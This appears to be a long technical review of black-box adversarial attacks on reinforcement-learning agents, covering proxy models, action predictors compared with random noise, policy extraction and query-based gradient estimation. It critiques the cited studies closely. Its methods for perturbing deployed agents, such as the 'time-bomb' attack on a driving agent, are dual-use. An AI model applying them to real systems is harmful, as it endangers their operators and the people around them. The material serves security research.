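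They also trained a surrogate in the real environment, with the same design as the victim, and treated its results as the upper bound. The proxies had different network designs, because a black-box attacker shouldn't know the victim's. Any gap between the surrogate's results and the proxies' therefore reflects differences in both design and task. Since the upper bound is itself a black-box attack, the retained damage can't be calculated.

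### How the proxies compared

The imitator was the most effective proxy and came close to the surrogate in all four games, against both DQN and PPO victims. Access to the game therefore seems to add little for an attacker who can overhear the actions. The value predictor generally needed a larger budget to do the same damage. Inkawhich and colleagues think this is because rare and variable rewards make value hard to predict precisely. Changes shared by all the Q-values also cancel out, which would weaken the value predictor even if its predictions were perfect. These results are all in charts, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

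The frame predictor, which receives the least information of the proxies, was generally the weakest, as expected. In Breakout, however, it roughly matched the imitator and the surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout being deterministic, with each frame following exactly from the one before, whereas the other games have moving elements outside the agent's control, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

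But an opponent that the agent doesn't control can still be predictable. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes the movements of the ball and the opponent in Pong as fully deterministic too. If this is right, determinism can't explain why the frame predictor did well in Breakout but not in Pong. A better explanation seems to be how much of the changing picture depends on the agent's actions, since Breakout has no opponent to predict. Breakout agents may also simply be easy to attack. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, surrogate-based FGSM retained about three quarters of its effect in Breakout and almost none in Pong. One could separate these explanations by adding moving objects to Breakout that don't affect play, and checking whether the frame predictor's attack gets weaker while the imitator's does not.

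### Why extra steps did not help

Inkawhich and colleagues also tried an iterative attack with momentum, which keeps a running total g of the gradients at successive steps:

g_{k+1} = μ · g_k + ∇_o L(o^k, y) / ‖∇_o L(o^k, y)‖₁,

where μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep. Each step then follows g instead of the latest gradient. The momentum steadies the direction and should stop the perturbation from fitting quirks of the model that produced it. To their surprise, it performed no better than the one-step attack.

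They attribute this to overfitting, since more steps fit the perturbation more closely to the proxy, whose loss differs from the victim's. They suggest that this happens even when surrogates are trained with the victim's own loss, because each reinforcement learning agent gathers its own experience and so learns a different response to the same inputs.

This is plausible because the iterative attack differs from FGSM only at pixels where the sign of the proxy's gradient changes between steps. If the proxy were exactly linear near the observation, each pixel would move in the same direction at every step, and the iterative attack would end at the same point as FGSM. The sign changes come from the proxy's curvature, and two networks with different tasks may well have broadly similar slopes but different curvature.

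Extra steps don't always harm transfer. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, the many-step attack EDGE transferred far better than FGSM in Pong, and the paper describes EDGE's optimization method as stable in black-box tests. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), some researchers who study image classifiers hold that iterative attacks transfer worse than single-step ones, while others hold that they transfer well if the gradients are properly guided. An easy, direct check for overfitting would be to measure whether the momentum attack raises the proxy's loss more than FGSM does while harming the victim no more.

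### Whether a related task is enough

Earlier work explained transfer between classifiers by the similarity of their decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where a model switches from one answer to another. A frame predictor has no such boundary, yet its perturbations can fool an agent. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore propose that a proxy only has to learn a task related to the victim's, because it will then use similar features of the input, which they call "the only necessary condition" for a transferable attack.

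The paper describes tasks as related when their gradients have a similar shape, which makes its claim about related tasks nearly true by definition and doesn't help an attacker choose a task in advance. The experiments also included only tasks that were expected to work. Testing a proxy trained only to copy the current frame would have shown how much the content of the task matters.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, ran something close to this missing test on image classifiers. Their attacker cannot query the target and has at most 20 images from two classes. Perturbations computed on a network that reproduces its input transferred poorly. Networks that restored rotated or shuffled images gave better results. The best proxy had to turn every image into a fixed example of its class, which required telling the classes apart. With this proxy and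 ten face images per attack, they cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity recognition system from 100% to 15.4%. All of these proxies output the same kind of image, so the difference lies in what they had to learn to produce it. Most of an Atari frame is the same from one step to the next, so a frame predictor largely learns to copy. Its poor results compared with the imitator's fit this pattern.

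How well an attack transfers also depends on how closely related the models' training data are. In *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked a language model that classified film reviews from the website IMDB, then gave the altered texts to models trained on other data. They measured the effect on each model as a share of the effect of a direct attack. The share was 0.74 for a model trained on other film reviews, 0.56 for one trained on Yelp reviews, 0.30 for a news classifier and 0.03 for a fake-news detector. Yet after brief retraining on the IMDB reviews, even the fake-news detector classified them with 84% accuracy, against 89% for the best of the four, so attacks can transfer poorly between two models even when one is easily retrained for the other's task.

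Their theory also suggests a better version of the gradient formula. It compares gradients after the best affine transformation of one model's outputs, so each output of one model can correspond to a weighted sum of the other's. This suits the frame predictor, because weighted sums of its thousands of predicted pixels could match a handful of action scores if the pixels around the paddle had the right weights. The eavesdropper doesn't know those weights, and the small constant that Inkawhich and colleagues add weights every pixel equally. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) describes an attack that doesn't use the output and instead reduces the variation inside an image network's intermediate layers. It needs no task-specific loss, and it transferred to models for object detection, segmentation and text detection. A similar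 attack on the frame predictor might work better than one on its predicted pixels.

Adversarial perturbations may not transfer even between two models trained on the same task. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred between them. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue, but a quadratic model can rely on it completely. Both models were still easy to fool, the linear one with ordinary perturbations and the quadratic one with changes to the two pixels, but neither kind of perturbation worked on the other model. The example is artificial, and agents that play the same game may seldom differ so sharply.

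Similar use of features may not be necessary either, at least against teams of agents. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sees only observations, as in the weakest snooping setting. Their network learns to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, and learns nothing about how the agents act. The attacker then searches for perturbations that make this prediction fail, so that the teammates no longer agree about, say, which enemy is the weakest. As few as 1,000 steps of recorded play could be enough to train the network.

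Andam and colleagues compared this attack with an imitator on 22 tasks. The attack often did at least as much damage, and in two StarCraft scenarios it did nearly as much as a white-box attack. Their imitator had only 5,000 steps of data, perhaps a thousandth of what Inkawhich and colleagues used, so it may have been a weak baseline. The attack works by setting teammates at odds, so it wouldn't apply to a single agent.

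The experiments on Atari agents support the narrower claim that models with very different outputs can supply useful perturbations, and that these models tend to be more useful the more directly their task depends on the victim's choices.

### What the saliency maps show

Inkawhich and colleagues looked for similar features with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that most affect a network's output. They used a method by Greydanus and colleagues that blurs a small region of the screen, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the whole screen. For a policy, a region's saliency is half the squared change in the network's raw action scores.

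In an example from Seaquest, the surrogate's map was very similar to the victim's, and the imitator's was the closest among the proxies. The value predictor's map emphasized the objects around the submarine, where future rewards would come from, more than the submarine itself. The frame predictor responded to anything that moved. The similarity of these maps to the victim's matches the ranking of the attacks. Greydanus and colleagues similarly found that, in single agents that output both a policy and a value, the regions that mattered most to one output were generally very different from those that mattered to the other.

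The maps don't establish that the gradients match, because they record only the size of the response to blurring. Squaring removes the response's direction, while FGSM uses only the direction of the gradient. Two networks could have identical maps and opposite gradients, and then a perturbation computed from one would help the other. Blurring also changes the picture differently from an adversarial perturbation.

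Similar saliency maps do not imply similar behaviour either. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, altered the score displayed on screen in Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. Some alterations made their agent play much worse, but the maps hardly changed. They also examined 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, and found that only three had more direct experimental support.

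The pictures of the perturbations are better evidence. On a Pong screen, the perturbations of capped length from the imitator and the value predictor looked much like the surrogate's, while those from the frame predictor were strong around the ball and paddles but more spread out. This is still only a visual comparison on one screen. Inkawhich and colleagues had trained the victims and had their weights, so they could have counted, over thousands of observations, how often each proxy's gradient had the same sign as the victim's, with more weight on the pixels that affect the victim most. Their explanation would have had much stronger support if that count had ranked the proxies in the same order as the damage they did.

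## Predicting an agent's actions, and comparing the attack with random noise

The imitator, which predicts the victim's action from the current observation, was the most effective proxy in the eavesdropping experiments. A few months after Inkawhich and colleagues described it, Zhao and colleagues published an attack that also predicts actions, but does so from the victim's earlier observations and actions, up to ten steps ahead. They found that random noise of the same size lowered the victims' scores almost as much as the attack.

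### Training the predictor

The attacker records 500 episodes of the trained victim at play, trains the predictor on 90% of them and tests it on the rest. The predictor is a sequence-to-sequence network, a design from machine translation that turns one sequence into another:

(a_t, …, a_{t+m−1}) = f( a_{t−n}, …, a_{t−1}; o_{t−n}, …, o_{t−1}; o_t ).

The network takes the victim's last n actions, its last n observations and the current observation, and predicts either the next action (m = 1) or the next ten (m = 10). Each input has its own branch, and the branches for the two histories contain LSTM layers, which carry information from one step of a sequence to the next.

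Zhao and colleagues had no formula for the history length n, so they searched for the best value. They trained a separate model for each candidate length, but only for 1% of the planned training time, because differences in accuracy showed up early. They then fully trained the model that had predicted best on the test episodes.

| Game | Accuracy, next action | Accuracy, next ten actions | History length (one action / ten) |
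|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% | 50 / 50 |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% | 10 / 5 |
| Pong | 97% | 97% | 2 / 10 |

The history length found by the search does not reliably show which observations the victim uses, although Zhao and colleagues took Pong's short history as a sign that the agent needs only recent ones. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and its four inputs are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation speed of the pole. A DQN with fixed weights chooses its push from those four numbers alone, so predicting the push does not require 50 earlier steps.

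The predictor may also be less capable than its accuracy in Pong suggests. The victims took no random exploratory actions, and Pong has little randomness, so many of the 500 episodes may have been nearly identical. That would explain why predicting ten actions was no harder than predicting one.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful gradient either. An agent that often repeats its last action is easy to predict from its past actions, but a predictor that used only those actions would have zero gradient with respect to the current observation, the only input the attacker can change. The imitator in the eavesdropping experiments did not take past actions as input. This may be one reason it transferred so well, though nobody has compared imitators with and without action history.

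### More changed actions, similar scores

The attack begins once the victim has played n steps and the history is full. At each later step, the attacker perturbs the current observation by using FGSM or PGD on the predictor. The attacker does not change the histories, since the victim has already stored those frames.

Zhao and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow (a version of DQN that combines several later improvements). They plotted the return, averaged over 20 runs, against the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and used Gaussian noise as the baseline. In Cartpole, FGSM and PGD changed the agent's action more often than noise of the same length, whichever algorithm had trained the agent. But noise reduced the return nearly as much, both in Cartpole and in the Atari games. In their 2019 preprint, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the perturbations do not outperform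 noise. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed 2020 version, they softened this to say that the perturbations often outperform noise "only marginally".

An attack can change more actions without lowering the return much further because the return has a floor. Cartpole gives one point for every step the pole stays up, and the attack starts after 50 steps, so no attack can push the return below 50. Suppose the pole falls 10 steps after a gradient attack begins and 15 steps after noise begins. The returns are 60 and 65, compared with perhaps 200 for an undisturbed agent, even if the gradient attack changed twice as many actions. With very small perturbations, the returns are also similar, but both stay high because most of the changed actions are ones where the agent was almost indifferent between left and right, and the next push corrects the error. The two attacks can produce clearly different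 returns only at perturbation sizes between these extremes.

The harm an attack does also depends on when the actions change. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used white-box FGSM on a Pong agent. Perturbing about 125 frames per episode at regular intervals did little, but perturbing about 120 frames chosen because the agent's value estimate was high did far more damage. An attack that changes many actions at unimportant moments can therefore do less harm than one that changes a few at important moments.

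A changed action also isn't necessarily a bad one. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, point out that making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst one more likely, so they aimed their gradient attack at the action with the lowest Q-value. This can't explain the Cartpole result, because Cartpole has only two actions, and making the best one less likely makes the worst one more likely. But it may well matter in Atari games. In Pong, for example, Kos and Song found that the six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and nothing), so an attack can change the action without changing how the paddle moves.

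### Why the attack may weaken as it succeeds

Attacks of this kind may also weaken as they proceed, because the predictor is trained only on recordings of undisturbed play. A good Cartpole agent keeps the pole close to upright, so the recordings contain almost no examples of it leaning far to one side. When the attack makes the victim push the wrong way, the pole leans further, and the predictor has little or no data on how the victim acts in that situation.

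A wrong prediction can make the attack help the victim. FGSM pushes the victim away from whichever action the predictor expects. If the predictor expects "left" when the victim is about to choose "right", the perturbation makes "left" less likely and, since there are only two actions, "right" more likely. This strengthens the victim's correct choice when one more error might have brought the pole down. Random noise doesn't depend on a model, so its effect doesn't fade in this way.

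The problem is well known in imitation learning. A program that learns to drive by copying a good driver sees few examples of how to recover after drifting off course, and its own mistakes carry it into unfamiliar situations. In the attack on Cartpole, the attacker would push the victim into such situations, and the better the attack worked at first, the sooner the predictor would have to predict actions in situations unfamiliar to it.

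Drift of this kind may have contributed to the weak results, but it can't explain the gap between changed actions and lost points. If the predictor's perturbations became no better than noise, they would also stop changing more actions than noise does. The eavesdropping experiments suggest that drift needn't be severe. The imitator learned only from undisturbed play, while a surrogate experiences many bad situations as it learns by trial and error, yet attacks using either one did similar damage. However, the imitator had a lot of data, perhaps 5.3 million observations. By comparison, 500 episodes of Pong would provide roughly 600,000, if an episode lasts about 1,250 steps, as the figures from Kos and Song imply.

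Zhao and colleagues could have measured drift directly by plotting how often the attack changed the victim's action against the time since the attack began. An attacker could also reduce drift by recording the victim's observations and actions during the attack and retraining the predictor on them. The attacker knows which perturbed observation the victim received and sees which action followed, so every step provides a new training example from the region unfamiliar to the predictor.

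### When noise is a strong competitor

The 2019 preprint calls the lack of a noise baseline a serious methodological deficiency in earlier work. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version omits this criticism. The criticism was fair for many papers, but Kos and Song had made the comparison two years earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. Their Pong agent played almost normally under uniform noise between 0 and 0.02 and badly under noise between 0 and 0.05, while white-box FGSM succeeded with ε = 0.001. To do comparable harm, the noise needed an L2 norm more than ten times that of the FGSM perturbation.

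In theory, an attack should have a large advantage over random noise on screen images and a small one on Cartpole. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change the classifier's answer. This factor is 2 for Cartpole, which has four inputs, and 84 for a single frame of 84 by 84 pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a factor of 15 or more in a worked example with 2,500 inputs.

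Even an attacker with little information should beat random noise when the observation is a screen image. *Robustness of classifiers* shows that an attacker who can search only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the best one. A predictor whose gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with the victim's would achieve 10% of the largest possible first-order effect, while noise on an 84 by 84 frame typically achieves about 1.2%. So noise's success in Cartpole isn't surprising, but its success in Space Invaders and Pong needs another explanation.

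The most likely explanation is that the budgets were too large. Kos and Song saw FGSM's advantage at perturbation sizes where noise was still harmless, and a comparison that starts at larger sizes would miss it. It's also possible that the predictor's gradient was poor. In the 2026 tests of the advantage-based attack, surrogate-based FGSM did almost no damage in Pong, so one-step transfer can fail there even without drift.

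The choice of norm slightly favours noise. When FGSM moves every input by ε, uniform noise between −ε and +ε is about 58% as long on average. Zhao and colleagues matched the perturbations by length, which makes the noise about 1.7 times larger than uniform noise with the same ε. About a third of the inputs then move by more than ε, and the largest change on an 84 by 84 frame is close to 4ε. Matching by length is legitimate, but FGSM is designed for a cap on each input and isn't the best attack for a fixed length. Still, a factor of 1.7 is much too small to cancel the advantage that Kos and Song measured for FGSM.

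The victim's training also affects the comparison with noise. Zhao and colleagues attacked ordinary agents, which even small amounts of noise can disrupt. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked agents hardened against noise, and their imitator still did about as much damage as a surrogate. Hardening can also weaken the attack itself, since Kos and Song found that an agent retrained with random noise resisted FGSM better. Defeating a hardened agent is therefore a stricter test of a gradient attack than beating noise on an ordinary agent.

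Even when an agent has few inputs, noise can do much less damage than an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary PPO agents that control simulated robots, with 11 inputs for Hopper and 17 for Walker2d. In Hopper, noise lowered the return from 3,168 to 2,915, and the strongest white-box attack lowered it to 734. In Walker2d, noise lowered the return from 4,620 to 4,480, and the strongest attack lowered it to 914. Noise therefore did about 10% of the white-box damage in Hopper and 4% in Walker2d, although the linear theory predicts a quarter or more of the largest first-order effect with so few inputs.

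This is partly because the rival attack is weak. Working on two small tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, Pattanaik and colleagues drew several random perturbations at each step and used the victim's value function to pick the most harmful. This did more damage than the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues, and Pattanaik's gradient attack, aimed at the worst action, did more than either. With four inputs, as in Cartpole, the best of 20 random directions typically has more than 80% of the largest possible first-order effect, compared with about 2% on an 84 by 84 frame. FGSM is therefore a weak standard in Cartpole even for an attacker who has the weights, so a tie with noise is little evidence of how much an attacker loses by not having them.

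In driving and robotics, random noise has generally been less effective than deliberate attacks. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) reports that a learned pattern steered a simulated car towards a chosen place off the road, while the car drove straight on under random patterns. Xiao and colleagues found that a fixed random perturbation was ineffective on a driving simulator. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, a transferred attack usually drove a physical robot off its track, while noise with the same budget never did.

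Zhao and colleagues found that transferred perturbations were barely more effective than random noise. This result holds for their predictor, on ordinary game-playing agents, at the perturbation sizes they tested, and later experiments give little reason to think it holds more generally.

### Changing an action after a delay

Zhao and colleagues claim that their attack has one advantage over random noise, which is that it can target a later action. Their predictor outputs ten future actions, so an attacker can compute how the current observation affects, say, the action five steps ahead, and perturb the current observation to change that action while leaving the observations in between clean. They call this a time-bomb attack, and give the example of an attacker who wants a truck full of explosive fuel to crash in five seconds, after the attacker has got out of the way.

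The perturbation can change the action at the chosen step only by changing the victim's action now, which leads to different situations later in the game. The predictor isn't ideal for planning this, because it was trained on true observations. Its gradient describes how the later action would differ if the ball really were a little lower, but the attacker changes only the image of the ball, not its actual position.

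To test transfer, Zhao and colleagues trained the predictor on a DQN agent and used it to attack A2C and Rainbow agents in Space Invaders and Pong, with ε = 0.3. The attack worked better against A2C, which they attribute to Rainbow being more complex. This is unexpected, since Rainbow builds directly on DQN and A2C does not. The attack also worked better in Space Invaders than in Pong. In the first version of the paper, they explain this by saying that Pong's physics is much simpler, and in the revised version, by saying that it is much harder.

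With ε above 0.7, the attack changed the intended action more than 70% of the time for every agent and game. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any screen a uniform grey, so an attacker with a budget above 0.7 can practically replace the frame. The success rates also need a baseline, because any early disturbance changes the rest of the game. If an agent used Pong's six actions equally often, then once its game had diverged, its action at any given step would differ from the one in the undisturbed game five times out of six by chance. Real agents favour some actions, so the true chance rate is probably lower, but the attack's advantage over noise depends on how far its success rate exceeds that chance rate. The attack also only makes the agent do something different, whereas an attacker who wanted to crash the truck would have to choose what it does five seconds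 later.

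## Copying a policy before attacking it

An attacker who can predict a victim's actions may try to copy the whole policy well enough to perform the victim's task. Researchers call this policy extraction or model extraction. It can be used to steal an expensive product, and it can also be the first stage of an attack that uses the copy as the surrogate. The imitator trained by eavesdropping on Atari agents was a simple copy of this kind.

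### Copies from ten episodes or fewer

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, copied agents that play Cartpole. Their attacker watches the victim, records its states, actions and rewards, and has a simulator of the task. They used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), a method designed to give a new agent a head start by learning from an expert's recordings. The copy outputs a Q-value for each action. For a recorded state s in which the victim took action a_v, the imitation part of its loss is

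J = max_a [ Q(s, a) + ℓ(a_v, a) ] − Q(s, a_v),

where ℓ is 0 for the victim's action and 0.8 for any other. If the copy's Q-values are 1.0 for the victim's action and 0.5 for the alternative, the loss is 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3. It reaches zero once the victim's action leads by 0.8. Other terms train the Q-values to predict future rewards. After 5,000 training steps on the recordings, the copy goes on learning by playing in the simulator.

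The victims were trained with DQN, A2C and PPO. Behzadan and Hsu gave the copies 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 recorded steps, which is two, five or ten episodes if the victim keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps. They stopped training before the copies could play optimally. They then computed FGSM perturbations on each copy and counted how often these also changed the victim's action.

| Victim | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 | 5,000 |
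|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3 changed actions per 500 (0.7%) | 78 (16%) | 175 (35%) |
| A2C | 22 (4%) | 151 (30%) | 156 (31%) |
| PPO | 75 (15%) | 113 (23%) | 174 (35%) |

Every copy was a Q-network, yet with 5,000 recorded steps the attack worked about as well on the A2C and PPO victims as on the DQN victim. With 1,000 steps, it barely worked on the DQN victim. The paper doesn't report how many perturbations fooled the copy, so it's hard to tell whether the copy was hard to fool or its perturbations didn't transfer to the victim. The paper also doesn't report the return under this attack or compare the attack with random noise, which is a strong baseline in Cartpole.

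In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu used the copy to help decide when to attack. Unlike the eavesdropper's imitator, a DQfD copy has Q-values, so it can estimate how much reward the victim would lose by taking a different action. They trained an adversary to choose, at each step, whether to make the victim take the action that the copy ranked lowest. With 5,000 recorded steps, the DQN victim lost 491 of a possible 500 points after seven interventions on average.

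This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the experiment assumed that every perturbation succeeds and so did not test transfer. A loss of 491 points also means that the episode lasted about nine steps, and the adversary intervened in roughly three quarters of them. Pushing the cart steadily in one direction topples the pole about as fast without requiring a copy of the policy.

### Inferring the training algorithm

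Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, studied an attacker who can run the victim in its normal environment and see the states and actions, but not the victim's action probabilities or Q-values. The attacker doesn't know the victim's training algorithm either, and Chen and colleagues argue that a copy trained with the wrong one will behave differently. So their attacker first infers the algorithm from the victim's actions:

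1. train 50 agents with each of five algorithms (DQN, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR) in the victim's environment;
2. record 50 action sequences from each agent, up to 200 actions long, for a total of 12,500 sequences;
3. train an LSTM classifier to name the algorithm from the actions alone;
4. run the victim and give its actions to the classifier.

The classifier's average accuracy over the five algorithms was 82% in Cartpole and 89% in Pong, compared with 20% for guessing. These figures may be slightly too high, because Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random into training and test sets. Sequences from one agent could appear in both, so the classifier could have learned to recognise individual agents. In a better test, which used Cartpole agents trained with other settings, average accuracy was still 78–80% when the learning rate or training time changed, and 72% when the victim's network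 had an extra layer.

The attacker then copies the policy with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other, the copy and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the copy's states and actions from the victim's, and the copy earns a reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the victim's. The copy trains in the environment, so it also learns what to do after its own mistakes. If the copy's return stays below the victim's, the attacker starts again.

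Chen and colleagues found that copies in Cartpole often matched the victim's return when trained with the victim's algorithm, but rarely did when trained with a different one. They also compared the action probabilities of the copy and the victim in each state, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For a PPO victim, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states. An agent trained from scratch with the same algorithm resembled the victim much less than the copy did.

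Chen and colleagues tested transfer in Pong, using FGSM perturbations of ε = 0.15, or about 38 grey levels. The table gives the share of perturbations that succeeded against each victim, as reported in the published version of their paper.

| Victim | Extracted copy | Best surrogate trained with another algorithm | Average of the four such surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 62% | 30% | 16% |
| ACER | 62% | 17% | 8% |
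| ACKTR | 42% | 30% | 22% |
| DQN | 24% | 16% | 11% |
| PPO | 16% | 15% | 10% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that extraction makes black-box attacks much more effective. But their copies both imitate the victim and share its training algorithm, while the other surrogates do neither. Huang and colleagues had already found that perturbations transfer better between agents trained with the same algorithm, even when neither imitates the other. The experiment doesn't compare the copies with agents trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm, although the attacker has 50 of these by the end of the first stage. It is therefore better evidence that inferring the algorithm helps the attacker than that copying the policy does.

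Even the value of knowing the victim's algorithm is uncertain. Behzadan and Hsu successfully attacked A2C and PPO victims using Q-network copies, though in a much simpler game. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, found that perturbations transferred between policies trained by different imitation learning algorithms. In Pong and Qbert, the learned attack in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* did about equally well whether its surrogates were trained with one algorithm or three. Knowing the algorithm may therefore matter most to an attacker using a simple method such as FGSM.

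### Right about every action, wrong about the attack

There are three ways to measure how good a copy is. The first is its return, which shows whether it can perform the task. The second is how often it chooses the same action as the victim in the same state. The third is how similar its input gradients are to the victim's, which shows whether the two policies respond alike to small changes in the observation. An attacker using FGSM needs the gradients to be similar.

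A copy can be perfect by the first two measures and still be useless by the third. Suppose an agent has two sensors, x₁ and x₂, that measure the same tilt and always agree in normal operation. The agent steers right if its score is positive and left if it is negative. The victim's score is 3x₁ − x₂, and the copy's is −x₁ + 3x₂. When both sensors read x, both scores equal 2x, so the copy steers as the victim does and earns the same return.

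Suppose both sensors read 0.1 and the attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1. To lower the copy's score, the attacker raises the first reading to 0.2 and lowers the second to 0. The copy's score falls from 0.2 to −0.2, and the copy steers left. But the victim's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, further toward the correct action. With the victim's own gradient, the attacker would have lowered the first reading to 0 and raised the second to 0.2, which would have brought the victim's score down to −0.2.

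More recordings of normal operation wouldn't reveal this error, even if they included the victim's scores, because the copy already matches those exactly. A single query with readings of 0.2 and 0 would expose it, because the victim would steer right and the copy left. Atari observations contain a lot of this redundancy. Most pixels are the same in all four stacked frames, so a copy can spread its weights over those frames differently from the victim.

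An owner can watermark a policy by training it to take particular actions in a few artificial states that never occur in play, then test a suspected copy in those states. Chen and colleagues found that copies of watermarked Cartpole agents earned the same return as the originals in normal play but did not reproduce the watermark. Matching the originals in play evidently did not make the copies match them in other states. Slightly perturbed observations are closer to normal play than the watermark states are, so a copy may disagree less with the original on them.

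A copy can also agree with the victim on most actions and still earn a different return. Chen and colleagues prove that a copy whose actions are close enough to the victim's will earn a similar return, but the proof compares the two on the same sequence of states. In real play, the copy's mistakes can compound. Some actions also affect the return far more than others. In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) copied the policy controlling a simulated robot arm that pushes an object towards a target and then waits for it to arrive. The copy earned only about 21% of the victim's return, and they think this may be because it had mostly learned to imitate the waiting.

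Attacks built on a poor copy of a policy can still work against the original. Behzadan and Hsu's Cartpole copies had not learned to play optimally, but perturbations crafted on them still transferred. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, attacks using a copy that predicted the controller's choice 79% of the time did about as much damage as attacks using one that was right 99% of the time.

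Matching the victim's gradients may not be the best goal for a copy either. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained by supervised learning with others trained by reinforcement learning. Perturbations from the supervised models cut accuracy to below 10% in most cases, while those from the reinforcement-learned models left every target model above 40%. The reinforcement-learned classifiers resisted attacks through their own gradients but were still vulnerable to perturbations from supervised models. If the same is true of agents, a copy trained by supervised imitation could produce better perturbations than an exact replica of the victim.

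Neither Behzadan and Hsu nor Chen and colleagues report how similar their copies' gradients were to the victims'. Chen and colleagues attribute their Pong results to closer gradients, but they didn't measure them. They measured action agreement only in Cartpole, so their results can't show whether the copies that agreed most with their victims were also the best surrogates.

### Limiting what the attacker can learn

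Of the limits these studies tested, the amount of data had the clearest effect on transfer. Cutting the recordings from 5,000 steps to 1,000 reduced the number of actions the attack changed by more than half for the PPO victim and by 98% for the DQN victim. Hiding action probabilities protects less, since Chen and colleagues made close copies in Cartpole from actions alone.

Zhuang and colleagues tested a defence against an attacker who can query the victim but has no access to its environment and doesn't know what the inputs mean or what their range is. This attacker draws random inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, trains a copy on the victim's answers, and shifts the distribution towards inputs where the copy is easiest to tell from the victim. The idea is that a policy behaves more simply outside the states it trained on, so inputs where it is hard to imitate are probably realistic.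 The defence answers with a random action whenever a query falls outside the range of inputs seen in training. Refusing to answer would protect the policy less well because it would reveal the range.

| Simulated robot | Copy's return as a share of the victim's | With random answers to out-of-range queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2d | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 4% |

Each of these copies took 50 million queries. The defence wouldn't affect an attacker who records normal operation, where every input is in range. Zhuang and colleagues also did not test whether perturbations from the copies transfer. The perturbations might transfer better than the copies' returns suggest, because the attacker draws each input independently, which would separate the two sensors in the example above.

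Another proposal, from Behzadan and Hsu, is to make the victim less predictable by having it choose at random among actions whose Q-values are close to the best. They did not test this, and the inequality in their published algorithm is reversed, so it would include actions with Q-values far from the best instead. Even a correct version might help the attacker, because a victim that varies its action only when the choice hardly matters reveals which moments are not worth attacking.

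Owners who publish recordings of a policy could corrupt them first, but this may make the attacker's copy less accurate without stopping the attack. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, corrupted recordings raised the error of the attacker's models by up to two orders of magnitude, yet the attack did between 0.15 and 25 times as much harm as it did with clean recordings, depending on the task and the budget. Recordings of a different policy for the same task worked about as well as the victim's own, with a median ratio of 1.03, so withholding the victim's recordings may not help if others are available.

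## Estimating a driving agent's gradient by queries

An attacker who can query the victim can estimate the gradient that FGSM needs by making small changes to the input and reading the output, without a copy of the victim's policy. Xiao and colleagues attacked a simulated car this way. Their attacker can query the victim's Q-values but doesn't know its architecture or training algorithm. This setup is meant to represent agents that a company ships to customers as a program or offers as an online service.

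### Two queries for every pixel

The attacker raises one coordinate of the observation by a small amount h, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

∂L/∂o_i ≈ [ L(o + h·e_i) − L(o − h·e_i) ] / 2h.

Here e_i is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. If the loss is 1.03 when a pixel is 0.01 brighter and 0.99 when it is 0.01 darker, the finite-difference estimate of the slope is 0.04/0.02 = 2. Measuring on both sides of the original value makes the largest error terms cancel, so the remaining error shrinks with the square of h.

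The attacker computes the loss L from the victim's outputs. Xiao and colleagues take the action with the lowest Q-value, the worst by the victim's own estimate, as the target. They turn the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and use the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the target as L. Lowering L pushes the victim towards the target action.

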